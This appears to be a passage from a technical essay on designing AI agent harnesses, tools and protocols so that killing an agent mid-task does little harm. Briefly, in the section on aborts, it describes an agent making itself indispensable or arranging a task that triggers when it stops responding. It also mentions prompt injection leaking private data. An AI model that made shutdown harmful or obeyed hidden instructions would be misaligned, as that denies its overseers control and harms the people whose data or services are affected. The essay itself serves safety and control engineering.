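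When a live agent waits like this, its user has to wait too. After a kill, the task has stopped anyway, so a clean-up program that starts three hours later has already waited longer than the longest delay in Li's simulation. For an action that isn't urgent, waiting until the next day and then checking may be a good way to handle a service that has no idempotency keys. The length of the wait is still based on a guess about the longest possible delay, because few services publish a maximum.

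If each request has an expiry time, say ten minutes after it is sent, and the service refuses expired requests, then any request not carried out by that time never will be. A fencing token also works if the process that takes over from a killed agent can use it to make the service refuse that agent's older requests. In both cases, the service's records may lag, so the process must still allow time for them to update before treating an empty result as proof that the action didn't happen.

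### A wrapper that checks before it retries

The wrapper built by Mansoor and colleagues sends each request with a key. If the reply is unclear, the wrapper pauses and runs a check written for that task, which returns "done", "not done" or "can't tell". It resends the request, with the same key, only if the check returns "not done". It hides this process from the model.

They compared it with an agent that retried failed calls directly and used no keys. The two tasks were activating a customer and recording an invoice. All 300 runs used Gemini Flash-Lite, at three levels of simulated faults. At the highest level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

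Those last two results for the customer task seem inconsistent, since the task requires exactly one welcome message. But the success check that Mansoor and colleagues describe covers the customer's status and activation date and doesn't count messages. They don't explain why a fifth of the runs still had duplicates when the wrapper attached a key to every attempt. Perhaps the simulated tools didn't enforce the keys, or the model repeated a step itself in slightly different words.

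In a separate comparison on the customer task, a version that checked but never resent did slightly better than the full wrapper. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and created duplicates in 28%. With so few runs, the gap could be due to chance. But it fits the case for caution after a kill, since every resend is another step that could go wrong.

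Li tried a version of the same idea on newer models and found almost no benefit for the strongest ones, which already check for themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 produced each effect exactly once in 77% of runs, with or without it. A more elaborate version did harm in one case. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the system would verify before any retry, it asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate on late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

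### Making a key that survives the kill

An idempotency key protects against a kill only if the process that resumes the work sends exactly the same key. How the harness generates the key and where it stores it therefore matter as much as whether the service accepts keys.

Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs as

*k* = hash(agent, action, details, time bucket),

where a hash turns any input into a short code, and the time bucket is the period in which the call falls. They don't give its length, so assume it is an hour. The agent sends a charge at 10:58 and dies. A replacement takes over at 11:03 and computes the key again. The bucket has changed from ten o'clock to eleven o'clock, so the key is different and the customer pays twice. If a retry comes *d* minutes after the original and buckets are *w* minutes long, the chance of crossing a boundary is *d*/*w* for any *d* up to *w*. Here that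 is 5/60, or one in twelve. A test that kills the agent a few times would probably miss it. After an hour or more, the key always changes.

The other inputs to the formula can change too. A restarted agent may have a new identity. A model that writes the request again may describe the same payment as "March invoice" instead of "invoice for March", which gives a different hash.

Leaving out the time causes the opposite problem. If the key depends only on the customer and the amount, and a customer buys the same thing twice in one day, the provider will treat the second purchase as a repeat of the first and never charge for it. In Pan and Hou's system, each tool builds its key from a list of input fields. If the list for a repair ticket were just the shop and the type of fault, reporting a coffee machine that broke again in the evening would return the morning's ticket instead of booking a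 new visit.

The key should instead come from the task and the step, such as "task 5183, first payment". The harness assigns the task number once, when the task begins, so a restart keeps the same number and a genuine second purchase gets a new one. The table compares the options for the charge sent at 10:58 and resent at 11:03.

| How the harness makes the key | Resending after the kill | A genuine second purchase at 11:20 |
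|---|---|---|
| At random, kept in memory | Charges twice | Charges correctly |
| At random, saved before sending | Charges once | Charges correctly |
| From the customer and amount | Charges once | Fails to charge |
| From the customer, amount and hour | Charges twice | Fails to charge if the 11:03 resend used the same hour's key |
| From the task and step | Charges once | Charges correctly |

A random key works as well as one built from the task and step, provided the harness saves the key before sending the request. Otherwise, a kill after sending but before saving would lose the key, as with the log of inverses. Stripe's libraries can generate keys for automatic retries, but Stripe tells developers to create and save their own key if retries span a program restart. The harness should save the full request with the key, because Stripe rejects a reused key if the request details differ.

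The model should have no part in choosing the key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a payment. In all ten trials, it made up a new reference and paid twice. Giving the model the right key to copy is safer, but some models can still pick the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tested this in RetryBench. They asked models to make a single decision after a timeout, told them the original key and explained that resending with it was safe. When that was the only key in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna used it in 40 decisions out of 40. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in only 10, resent with the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes with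 any label.

The benchmark has 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off. In the other half, where the models had no idempotency key to use, two of them became 17 to 27 percentage points less likely to retry when "retry" was listed first. Whether a customer pays twice shouldn't depend on small differences in wording and layout. A log full of keys from other calls could easily confuse a restarted agent in the same way, so the harness should look up the key for the step and attach it without involving the model.

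### When the key expires

Services keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and may then delete them, while version 2 has a 30-day window. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a 30-minute window for its subscription billing service.

Suppose an operator kills an agent just after it sends a charge through the older Stripe interface, and the charge goes through. She spends a week finding out what went wrong, then restarts the task. The harness resends the request with the original key and details from its log. If Stripe has deleted the key, it treats the request as new and charges the customer again. With a 30-minute window, a delay of just over half an hour could cause the same problem.

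Stripe advises resending a request only within 24 hours of the original. After that, the caller should not resend it with either the old key or a new one. It should look up the payment and Stripe's record of the request, and if those don't show whether the payment went through, contact Stripe before trying again. The harness therefore also has to save the time of the first attempt and refuse to resend automatically after 24 hours. Stripe also lets callers attach their own identifier to a payment. If the harness puts the task and step there, a process that takes over after a kill can still find the charge a week later, when the key no longer works.

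Checking is more reliable by then, because a request is much less likely to still be in flight after a week than after a minute. A survivor should rely on the key soon after a kill and on the records long after it.

A delayed request can still repeat an action if it arrives after the service has deleted its key. Suppose the original request gets stuck at noon and the survivor resends it at 12:05 under the same key. The service charges the card, then deletes the key at 12:35. When the original arrives at 12:40, the service treats it as new and charges the customer again, even though both requests carried the same key. To prevent this, the service has to keep keys for longer than any request can be delayed, or refuse requests that are too old.

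### What a key does not do

Idempotency makes it safe to repeat a call. It doesn't finish a half-done task or remove one.

Suppose all five calls in the earlier plan change carry idempotency keys that work perfectly, and the agent is killed after charging the first payment but before cancelling the old plan. If nobody resumes the task, the customer keeps paying for both plans, as she would have without keys. The keys help only once somebody restarts the task, when the harness can rerun all five calls from the beginning. The first two then return their saved replies, and the last three take effect for the first time.

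Those saved replies may be out of date. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* says a service should return the same response to a repeated request even if the state of the system has changed since. If an employee noticed the double plan and cancelled the new one by hand, the repeated first call would still report that the new subscription exists. The agent would then cancel the old plan, leaving the customer with none. The harness should therefore read the current state before it runs any step for the first time.

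Resending a charge to find out what happened to it will charge the card if the original was lost, even though the operator may have killed the task on purpose. An operator who wants the charge gone can resend it under the same key to get a definite answer, and then refund it. But a customer who had never paid would then see a charge and a refund on her statement, and the company might lose the processing fee. If the operator has time, it is better to wait and check the records.

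A service could spare her the choice by letting callers cancel a key. If the service had already carried out the request, it would return the details of the charge so she could refund it. If it hadn't, it would record the key as cancelled and refuse the original request if it arrived later. The clean-up program could then stop a lost or late payment without first making it.

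## How far the design reaches in open-ended tasks

A designer knows the steps of a plan change in advance and can make each one safe. Companies also give agents open-ended tasks, such as cutting a cloud bill or organising an office move, where nobody knows beforehand what the agent will do. An optimist could argue that good tools make even these tasks safe to interrupt:

1. Every change the agent makes passes through a tool.
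2. Every tool stages its changes, holds them back, can reverse them, lets them expire or makes them safe to repeat.
3. Therefore a kill at any moment does no harm.

A designer can't use this argument to justify ignoring the task and working only on the tools, because both premises have exceptions and the conclusion doesn't follow even when they hold.

### Tools that can do anything

A tool called "cancel booking" has one effect, so its designer can work out how to make it safe, but a shell runs any command the agent writes. Suppose an agent has a shell in place of the five billing tools and writes a script that sends the same five requests. The harness logs a single call, so the log has three possible states instead of eleven: not started, started, or finished. After a kill in the middle, the log shows only that the script started. Any number of the five requests may have gone through, and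 the script may still be running. Chen and colleagues explain that Cordon refers a half-finished command to a person because the system can't prove how far the command got.

Browser clicks are just as hard to classify, because one click may open a menu and the next may buy a flight. If the browser tool holds every click, the agent can't browse, but if it holds none, a kill can come just after a purchase.

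Agents also make their own tools. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that act by writing code. It distinguishes the tools that a system's builders provide from the code that an agent creates while it works, which includes temporary tools, workflows and reusable skills. A designer who promises that every tool is safe is therefore also promising this about tools that the agent hasn't written yet.

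Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that if an agent can run arbitrary programs, no filter that inspects its commands before they run can always be right. They define a dangerous program by what it does, so rewriting it in different code doesn't make it safe. The agent in their proof asks to run a harmless program *p* on an input *x*, and if *p* halts, it then asks to run a dangerous program *q*. The agent is dangerous exactly when *p* halts on *x*. No algorithm can tell for every program and input whether the program will halt, so none can always tell whether such an agent is dangerous.

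They also show that any algorithm for predicting safety is wrong about some agent, by constructing an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method stays practical as the system grows.

These results rule out perfect prediction, but staging doesn't depend on prediction. In one of Cordon's test cases, a routine-looking helper command added text to a file that controls remote logins. Cordon ran the command in a private copy, found the change and blocked the commit. If the staged file is a program, judging what it will do later is subject to the same limit. A filter can also refuse every command it doesn't recognise, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

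The practical answer is to put the shell in a sandbox with no outside connection and to provide narrow tools for everything that has to leave it. This works well for programming, but an agent organising an office move needs the websites of movers, electricians and furniture shops, and few of them offer a narrow tool. Every site the designer allows is another place where a request can take effect before anyone has classified it. Cordon either rejects tools that can't describe their effects or records their use as a violation. Whatever takes over after a kill can use that record to see where to look, but the request has already taken effect.

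### What people know and what they have done

Suppose a company wants to sell a warehouse and has an agent ask three firms in confidence whether they might buy it. An operator kills the agent after the second email. Both emails arrived and no tool call has an uncertain outcome, but two firms now know that the warehouse is for sale. One of them mentions it to the tenant, who starts looking for other premises.

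None of the usual designs helps here, because the agent can't continue without the firms' answers, and nobody can make the firms forget what they have read. The agent could have described the warehouse by size and region and left out the address until a firm showed interest, but the design of an email tool can't determine what the agent chooses to write.

People also act on what they read. Suppose the agent is arranging a company dinner and tells a caterer to expect 80 guests. The caterer buys the food on Thursday, and on Friday an operator kills the agent before it has sent any invitations. Somebody can still cancel the order, but either the company or the caterer has to pay for the food. Cancelling before Thursday would have cost nothing. No log records when the caterer bought the food, so an undo program can't determine whether cancelling is still free.

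Most messages do little damage if the agent is killed after sending them, and a test of harmlessness allows for small losses. But an email tool handles a lunch order and a confidential offer in the same way.

### Safe calls with an unsafe sum

Suppose every tool is as good as it can be. A water company needs at least one technician on call on Friday night. Anna and Ben have the shift, and an agent is reassigning it to Carla and Dev.

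| Calls finished | On call on Friday | If the agent dies here |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anna and Ben | Somebody answers the phone |
| Remove Anna | Ben | Somebody answers the phone |
| Remove Ben | Nobody | A burst pipe floods a street all night |
| Add Carla | Carla | Somebody answers the phone |
| Add Dev | Carla and Dev | Somebody answers the phone |

All four calls are reversible and safe to repeat. Each removal is also harmless alone, because removing only Ben would leave Anna on call. The harm comes from the two removals together, so a tester who tries the calls one at a time will find nothing wrong.

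Chen and colleagues give a general reason why checking single calls fails. Let *H* be the full history of a run and *π*(*H*) the part available to a safety check. If *π*(*H*) = *π*(*H′*) for a harmful history *H* and an acceptable history *H′*, the check can't reliably allow only the acceptable one. For example, a check given only "remove Ben from Friday" gets the same input whether or not Anna is still on call. Franco and Gershenson find the same problem in groups of agents, where agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

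The scheduling service could refuse any removal that leaves a night uncovered. That works if somebody has written the rule and one system holds all the names. If Ben is a contractor whose shifts are in another firm's system, neither system can check whether the night is covered.

Testing every combination isn't realistic either, because in an open-ended task the tester doesn't have the list of calls to begin with.

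### How much to commit at once

The designer could make all four schedule changes take effect together. Cordon does this for whole tasks, so one unit can span many model replies and retries. But an office move takes weeks, and a unit that long causes other problems.

Colleagues can't use any of the results until the commit, and the work may be out of date by then. If there is a 2% chance in any hour that somebody changes a record the unit depends on, the chance of a conflict over 40 hours is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55%. A kill also destroys more work with a longer unit, since a kill at a random moment loses half a unit on average. And a person has to review 40 hours of changes in one sitting. In the evaluation of Cordon, tasks took about a quarter less time on average than without it, but that figure leaves out the wait for approvals, which is likely to grow with the size of the unit.

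With half-hour units, a kill loses at most half an hour of work. But a 40-hour task then has 79 points between units, and a kill at any of them leaves the world in a state that nobody meant to keep. Mohammadi and colleagues ask which effects must settle together. In an open-ended task, the agent may find that out only after some of them have settled. Even if it knew in advance, irreversible effects at unconnected companies can't settle together.

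*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) puts the boundary where the agent has checked its work. It defines an agentic transaction as a bounded sequence of steps ⟨*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>⟩ towards a task, where each step consists of what the model can see, the action it takes and the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of its rules. Otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for its effects, so that "no invalid side effects remain".

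In their data-analysis agent, each unit is one cycle in which the agent explores the data with read-only code, runs its analysis, and validates the result. To validate, the agent looks for errors, has a model criticise the work, and uses a small second model to measure whether the evidence makes its decisions more plausible. If a check fails, the agent discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice. Failed attempts don't reach its memory or the shared workspace.

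Sun and colleagues tested their agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks. With the same Qwen model, their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, at 77.4% to 74.2%. These gains required more than twice as many coding steps. On the environmental tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could leak into later work, which suggests that isolating failed attempts helps an agent even if nobody kills it.

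Sun and colleagues did not kill the agent in these tests. Its workspace keeps only validated units, so a kill in the middle of a cycle should lose little more than that cycle's work. But the tasks were file analyses, where discarding an attempt removes it. No system can promise that compensating for a caterer's order will leave nothing behind. The validation also checks whether a step is correct, and removing Ben from Friday is a correct step. Before a commit, the agent's tools should also check that the result would be acceptable if the agent did nothing more, for as long as it might take somebody to notice.

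### Moving a live database column in four steps

Database engineers meet this condition with a method usually called expand and contract. When the shop's commit converted prices from dollars to cents by replacing three files one after another, a kill partway through could make customers pay a hundred times too much. If the prices are in a live database, the agent can instead make the change in four steps.

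| Step | What programs read | If the agent dies during or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column, `price_cents` | Dollars | The shop has a column it doesn't use |
| 2. Write every new price to both columns, then copy the old prices over | Dollars | Some products have no price in cents, but nothing reads that column |
| 3. Switch the programs to the new column, one by one | Dollars or cents | Every program gets the same price |
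| 4. Drop the old column | Cents | The change is complete |

Each step is safe only if certain details are right. Microsoft (2026) advises allowing the new column to be empty at first, because existing rows have no values for it yet. PlanetScale warns that if the database required a value, a program that isn't written to supply one could cause an error when it creates a row. In the shop, employees would be unable to add products until somebody finished the change.

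In the second step, both writes should go in one transaction, as sysdesign-wiki recommends, so that a kill leaves both prices updated or neither. The copying has to wait until every program writes to both columns. Otherwise an old program could change a price in dollars after the agent had copied it, and the price in cents would be wrong. The copying can stop at any row, since whoever resumes it can look for rows that have no price in cents.

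Before the third step, the agent has to check that the two columns agree for every product. The fourth step comes last because it destroys data. Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* removes the old column only once nothing reads it. If the agent is killed before removing it, the shop can run for months with a spare column. The worst likely outcome is that a new programmer updates one column and forgets the other.

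The same order fixes the on-call schedule. If the agent adds Carla and Dev before it removes Anna and Ben, somebody is always on call, and a kill costs the company at most a night's extra pay. But sometimes the overlap is itself the problem, as with the customer who had two plans, and sometimes an overlap is impossible, as with two tenants and one flat. The method also depends on a shared transaction. sysdesign-wiki excludes writes to separate stores, such as a database and a search index, and most of an office move consists of writes to separate companies' systems.

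Engineers know these four steps because thousands of them have moved columns. For an unfamiliar change, the agent has to find a safe sequence itself, and there may not be one.

### When stopping is the harm

Some tasks have no safe place to stop. If an agent runs a water plant, a kill leaves the plant without a controller, even between calls. If the agent had never started, staff would have been running the plant, so whatever goes wrong after the kill counts as harm. A thermostat can take over a boiler because a building cools slowly. For faster or more complicated systems, engineers use the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-tested controller is ready to replace a complex one.

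The standby controller can be very simple. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its standby controller, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the recoverable states as those from which the standby controller can take over and keep the system within its limits from then on. A system can be within its limits but already beyond recovery, like a car that hasn't hit the wall but can no longer brake in time, so the switch has to happen early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin for this switch, using the fastest rate at which the system can change and the time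 between checks.

Suppose a water tank overflows at 5 metres and the level can rise by at most *v* = 10 centimetres a minute. The standby controller checks the level every minute (*c* = 1) and needs four minutes to open a drain (*d* = 4) that can carry away more water than comes in. The margin is

*v*(*c* + *d*) = 10 × (1 + 4) = 50 centimetres.

If the standby controller takes over whenever the level reaches 4.5 metres, the tank is always recoverable, and an operator can kill the agent at any time.

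The standby controller needs its own readings, its own control of the drain, and something to run on that the kill doesn't stop. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers of a drone receive the sensor data and calculate commands all the time, so the second can take over without catching up. Somebody also has to know which states are recoverable, and according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this requirement still limits such designs. Identifying those states takes one line of arithmetic for a tank but is a research problem for an electricity network.

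A negotiation has recoverable states too. Suppose an agent is renewing a company's office lease, and the landlord's offer lapses at 5 pm on Friday. An operator kills the agent at 4:30. A manager needs two hours to read the correspondence and get authority to sign, so the company loses its office. The last safe moment for a kill was 3 pm. For a later kill to be safe, the company needs to have in place by then either a manager already following the talks or a fallback, such as a written one-week extension.

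The manager also needs a handover note with the latest offers, everything the agent has promised, the most it was allowed to pay, and the deadline. Carey and Everitt write that shutdown should ideally end a system's influence and return control responsibly to the user. A killed agent can't write a note, so the harness has to update it after every exchange. The note should also list messages that are still on their way, because a counteroffer that reaches the landlord at 4:45 could undo what the manager agreed at 4:40. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* counts a task as safely complete only if it stays safe after every effect that a service has already accepted, and it records a handover as a separate outcome.

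### Building the abort into the plan

Standby controllers and handover notes are for work that has to continue, but some work continues when it should stop. In a thought experiment in *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an AI has to paint a car pink and builds tiny self-copying machines to do it. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines keep copying. An abort button would also stop the machines, because the AI would have built them to all destroy themselves on a single instruction. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if carrying out part of it and then aborting has very little effect on the world overall.

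A marketing agent could cause a milder version of this. It emails a 20-dollar discount code to 1,000 customers, who forward it to their friends. The email tool works correctly, but killing the agent afterwards doesn't deactivate the code. If 5,000 people use it, the shop loses 100,000 dollars. In an abortable version, the code expires after a week, only the first 500 customers can use it, and the manager can cancel it at any time. The shop can lose at most 10,000 dollars.

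The AI Yudkowsky describes is still running when it needs to give the abort instruction. An agent can't give one after a hard kill, so a person or an expiry date has to trigger the abort.

A tool designer who has seen this happen can make every discount code expire. But in an open-ended task, the agent will start things that no designer foresaw, such as a bidding war between suppliers or a chain of subcontractors. Only the planner can tell that a plan relies on something that keeps going without the agent. For a plan with steps *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the planner therefore needs an abort *a*<sub>*k*</sub> for each *k*, so that the first *k* steps and *a*<sub>*k*</sub> together change little. An abort that works after three steps may not work after seven. This is hard even in theory. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* rates safe aborting as more difficult than safe shutdown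 and suggests solving shutdown first.

It is also unclear how to measure "little". *Low impact* describes ways a simple measure can go wrong. An AI that cures cancer while trying to leave everything else as it was might kill people to keep the death rate constant. An abort has a similar flaw if it takes back deliveries that customers were glad to get. In another of the paper's examples, two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other did nothing. Each concludes that acting changes almost nothing compared with doing nothing, though together they change a great deal. A standby agent could distort a kill test in the same way. If the standby would have made the same mess in the never-started world, the test finds no harm, so that world has to leave out the standby as well.

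The last difficulty is that an agent can make stopping it harmful. The crudest way is to set up a task that starts when the agent stops responding, but it can also happen without intent. Suppose an agent running a warehouse has orders to save money. It ends the contract with the temporary staff, then lets the licence for the old planning software lapse. A manager approves each step, and each is sensible. Six months later nobody can run the warehouse without the agent, and killing it would stop deliveries for days.

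No tool call in that story is unsafe. A kill test that covers one day's work at a time could also miss the problem, because the warehouse would already lack staff and software even if the agent had never started work that day. The comparison has to go back to the day before the company installed the agent.

Theorists have tried to build the right preferences into the agent. In a comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Paul Christiano ranks an AI's possible responses to an order to turn off. The best is to turn off promptly and shut down the other systems it has started, and the next best is to turn off without cleaning up. He ranks deliberately leaving debris equal to not turning off. After a hard kill, an operator who finds debris can't easily tell whether the agent left it on purpose.

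*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals, including deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach and having a low impact. Each goal has so much more weight than the next that success at the task can't outweigh the safety goals. Such an agent should be less inclined to make itself indispensable. But low impact has to apply to every point where the agent might be stopped, as well as to the finished plan. For example, a new on-call schedule changes almost nothing once it is complete, but leaves nobody to answer the phone if the agent is killed halfway through setting it up.

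A company that can't inspect its agent's preferences can still measure how much it depends on the agent. It can keep the old way of working usable and switch the agent off for a day every few months, with staff ready to step in. If its warehouse ships half the usual orders that day, the company knows roughly how much a real kill would disrupt shipping, and it can rehire people before it needs to kill the agent.

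## Who has to build it

At least seven parties have a part in making a hard kill harmless, and none of them can do the whole job. For example, a company can practise running its warehouse without the agent, but it can't make its mail provider recognise a repeated email.

### Seven parties and one invoice

An accounting firm's agent asks a mail service to send a client a $900 invoice, and an operator kills the harness before the reply arrives. If somebody resends the request and the original was only delayed, the client gets two invoices and may pay both.

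Only the owner of the mail service can rule this out. Every copy of the request has to reach the service's servers before an email goes out, so the service can compare idempotency keys, refuse a request that is too old, or let a clean-up program cancel one that is still waiting. But the service has no access to the rest of the agent's task, so it can't hold the invoice until the task commits. As a rough substitute, it can delay every email by ten minutes. To support keys, the owner has to store them, change old code, and promise to keep them working for years.

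Whoever writes the tool, or the adapter that connects it to the harness, knows what each call does, so they can record which calls can be undone, such as a hotel booking, and which can't, such as an email. If the mail service ignores idempotency keys, the tool can check the Sent folder before it sends again. This works as well as a key unless the original request arrives after the check. Mohammadi and colleagues needed only about 17 lines of code for each Atomix adapter, but someone has to update an adapter whenever the service changes.

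The people who maintain a protocol can define what a cancellation or a hint means, so that any harness can work with any tool. They can also define a guarantee, but they can't make a server keep it. Their mistakes take a long time to remove. An outdated feature stays in place for at least twelve months under the policy that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with its July revision.

Only the harness maker can record each call and its key before the call is sent. It can also make the kill command cancel held messages and pending approvals. For outside services, it can imitate staging with an outbox and imitate undo with a log of inverse operations, as long as the agent can't bypass them through a shell or browser. These safeguards cost little to run, but building them takes time away from features that customers notice sooner.

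An operating system can end every process the agent has started, keep its file changes in a private layer, and prevent the agent from committing them itself. A cloud provider can switch off a rented server when its lease ends. Either can block the agent's network traffic, but neither can recall an invoice the agent has already sent.

The deployer, here the accounting firm, decides how much harm is acceptable. It knows whether a second invoice would annoy the client or trigger a second payment, and who is on duty on Sunday. It also chooses the services and gives the clean-up program its own credentials. When a service lacks a safeguard, the firm can have an employee check the records after every kill, which is slow and depends on that employee.

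The model developer can train a model to put the irreversible step last, report honestly what is unfinished, and check before resending, although an agent that has been killed can't do that check.

| Party | What only it can supply | What it can merely imitate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service owner | Refusal of repeated or outdated requests | Holding an effect until the whole task is ready | Changes to old code, and years of support |
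| Tool or adapter author | A correct description of each call and its inverse | Keys, by checking records before resending | An update whenever the service changes |
| Protocol maintainers | One shared meaning for hints and cancellation | Guarantees, by writing rules they can't enforce | Slow agreement, and mistakes that last a year or more |
| Harness maker | A saved record of each call before it leaves | Staging and undo for outside services | Engineering that few customers notice |
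| Operating system or cloud provider | An end to every process on its machines, and limits the agent can't change | Control of outside effects, by blocking the network | Work deep in the platform |
| Deployer | The limit on harm, the choice of services, a person on duty | Missing safeguards, by checking records by hand | Staff time and dearer services |
| Model developer | A model that plans work it can safely break off | Recovery, by teaching the model to check first | Training and testing |

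One company can hold several of these roles. A bank that publishes its own tool server is both service owner and tool author, so it can offer a key and describe it correctly in the same release.

### Four hints that a client can't rely on

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four hints to each tool. Each hint is true or false, with a default if the server omits it. The last column below shows how each hint applies to a call that was unfinished when the agent was killed.

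| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What it suggests after a kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | The clean-up program can skip the call |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and not only add them | True | Something may be missing |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same details has no further effect | False | The clean-up program can send the call again |
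| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside systems or people | True | An outsider may have seen the effect |

A harness that follows the defaults assumes that a tool without hints may destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. That is the right assumption after a kill, and it means the harness refers any call whose outcome is uncertain to a person.

None of the hints covers reversibility, though readers can easily mistake `destructiveHint` for one that does. Sending an email only adds something, so a developer can correctly mark an email tool as not destructive, even though nobody can unsend the email. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin might count as destructive, even though the user can easily restore them. A harness that warns the user only about destructive tools would then warn about moving the files but not about sending the email. The hints also don't show whether a tool accepts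 an idempotency key or how long the service keeps it.

A harness can't rely on the hints in any case, because the server's author supplies them and nothing checks them. According to a March 2026 blog post from Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the design what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every field a hint, telling clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server, and leaving the rest to each client. Developers should never base a decision to use a tool on hints from an untrusted server, according to the protocol's C# documentation page, *Class ToolAnnotations*. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed, so a false hint from one may go unchallenged.

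An honest mistake does more harm when it marks an unsafe tool as safe to repeat than when it does the reverse. If a developer forgets to mark a safe tool as idempotent, a person spends a few minutes checking a call that the clean-up program could have repeated, whereas wrongly marking a payment tool as idempotent leads the program to charge the customer twice. A harness should therefore accept a hint that a tool is unsafe to repeat from anybody, but test any hint that a tool is safe before relying on it.

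Figures on how many tools set the hints are scarce. The blog post reports that many servers omit them and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, but it gives no count. Developers copy from the protocol's own example server, Everything, but only one of its 18 tools had hints until the project accepted a change in May 2026, more than a year after the hints entered the standard (olaservo, 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*). Everything is a single demonstration server, so it can't represent the thousands that companies run.

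Checking whether a tool's declared properties are correct is harder than checking whether they are present. A tester could call each tool twice with the same inputs on a test account and compare the service's records, which would expose most false claims of idempotency. Judging reversibility takes more thought. The draft ratings in *Can You Undo It?* often proved too mild on review, and tool authors working alone would probably be too optimistic as well.

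### What the proposals would add

By March 2026, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in production. Another would add a broad set of annotations for governance and the user interface. The other three would mark secrets, unsafe output and trusted tools. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering how the five proposals fit together.

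Much of this work is about preventing leaks. An agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages outside can follow an instruction hidden in the strangers' text and give the data away. Better labels would let a harness detect when one session combines all three abilities. Labels for leaks don't help a clean-up program decide what to do with a half-finished booking. The reversibility labels proposed in *Can You Undo It?* would help more.

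A fixed label is too simple for many bookings, though, because how reversible they are changes over time. The hotel, for example, cancels for free until 6 pm but keeps the full price after midnight. The group is also discussing whether a server should be able to work out some annotations when it is called, and whether replies should have annotations too. A reply could then include the cancellation deadline, but the deadline would be lost if the kill came before the harness saved the reply. To prevent this, the server would have to either give the deadline before it acts, which fits a related proposal for checks before a call, or let the clean-up program look it up later.

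Model Context Protocol suggests asking whether each proposal is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong, so a hint about whether an action can be undone is good enough for a user choosing between two tools. A program about to repeat a payment needs a contract, which is useful only if it is true. The service therefore has to enforce the promise, and someone has to be liable when it fails.

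### Cancelling a call and cancelling a task

Since the July revision, a tool server on the web has to treat a lost connection as a cancellation. The server should then stop the work and free what it was using, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work is finished or can't be cancelled, according to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*. It should also send no reply to a cancelled request, and a client should ignore a reply that comes anyway. An operator who cancels a call just before killing the agent therefore shouldn't expect the protocol to report whether the invoice went out, so the clean-up program has to check with the mail service.

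The tool's author also has to build in a way to stop the work. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby explains that the library never forces a tool to stop. A long-running tool has to keep checking for cancellation and exit by itself, so it runs to the end if its author left out the check.

A tool that stops when cancelled can still leave work half done. If one tool call changes a customer's plan in five internal steps, the cancellation can arrive after the second and leave the customer with two plans. A brief network fault has the same effect as a kill, because the server can't distinguish between them. Under the new rule, a tool's own kill points therefore matter even when nobody kills anything, and the tool's author has to run the same sweep of tests on its internal steps.

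The revision also removed sessions, which used to link a client's calls to one another. If a server has to keep data between calls, such as a half-filled order, it now gives the model a label for that data, and the model sends the label back with the next call. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the label and pass it between tools. If the harness has logged the label, a clean-up program can use it to find the order after a kill. But the server no longer has a session to close, so the order and any lock on it need their own time limits.

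Another change helps tools that ask for confirmation. A server used to hold a connection open while it waited for the user's answer. Now it returns the question, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the agent is killed before the user answers, no request is left open. This is safe only if the tool asks before it changes anything, because the repeated call runs the tool again from the start.

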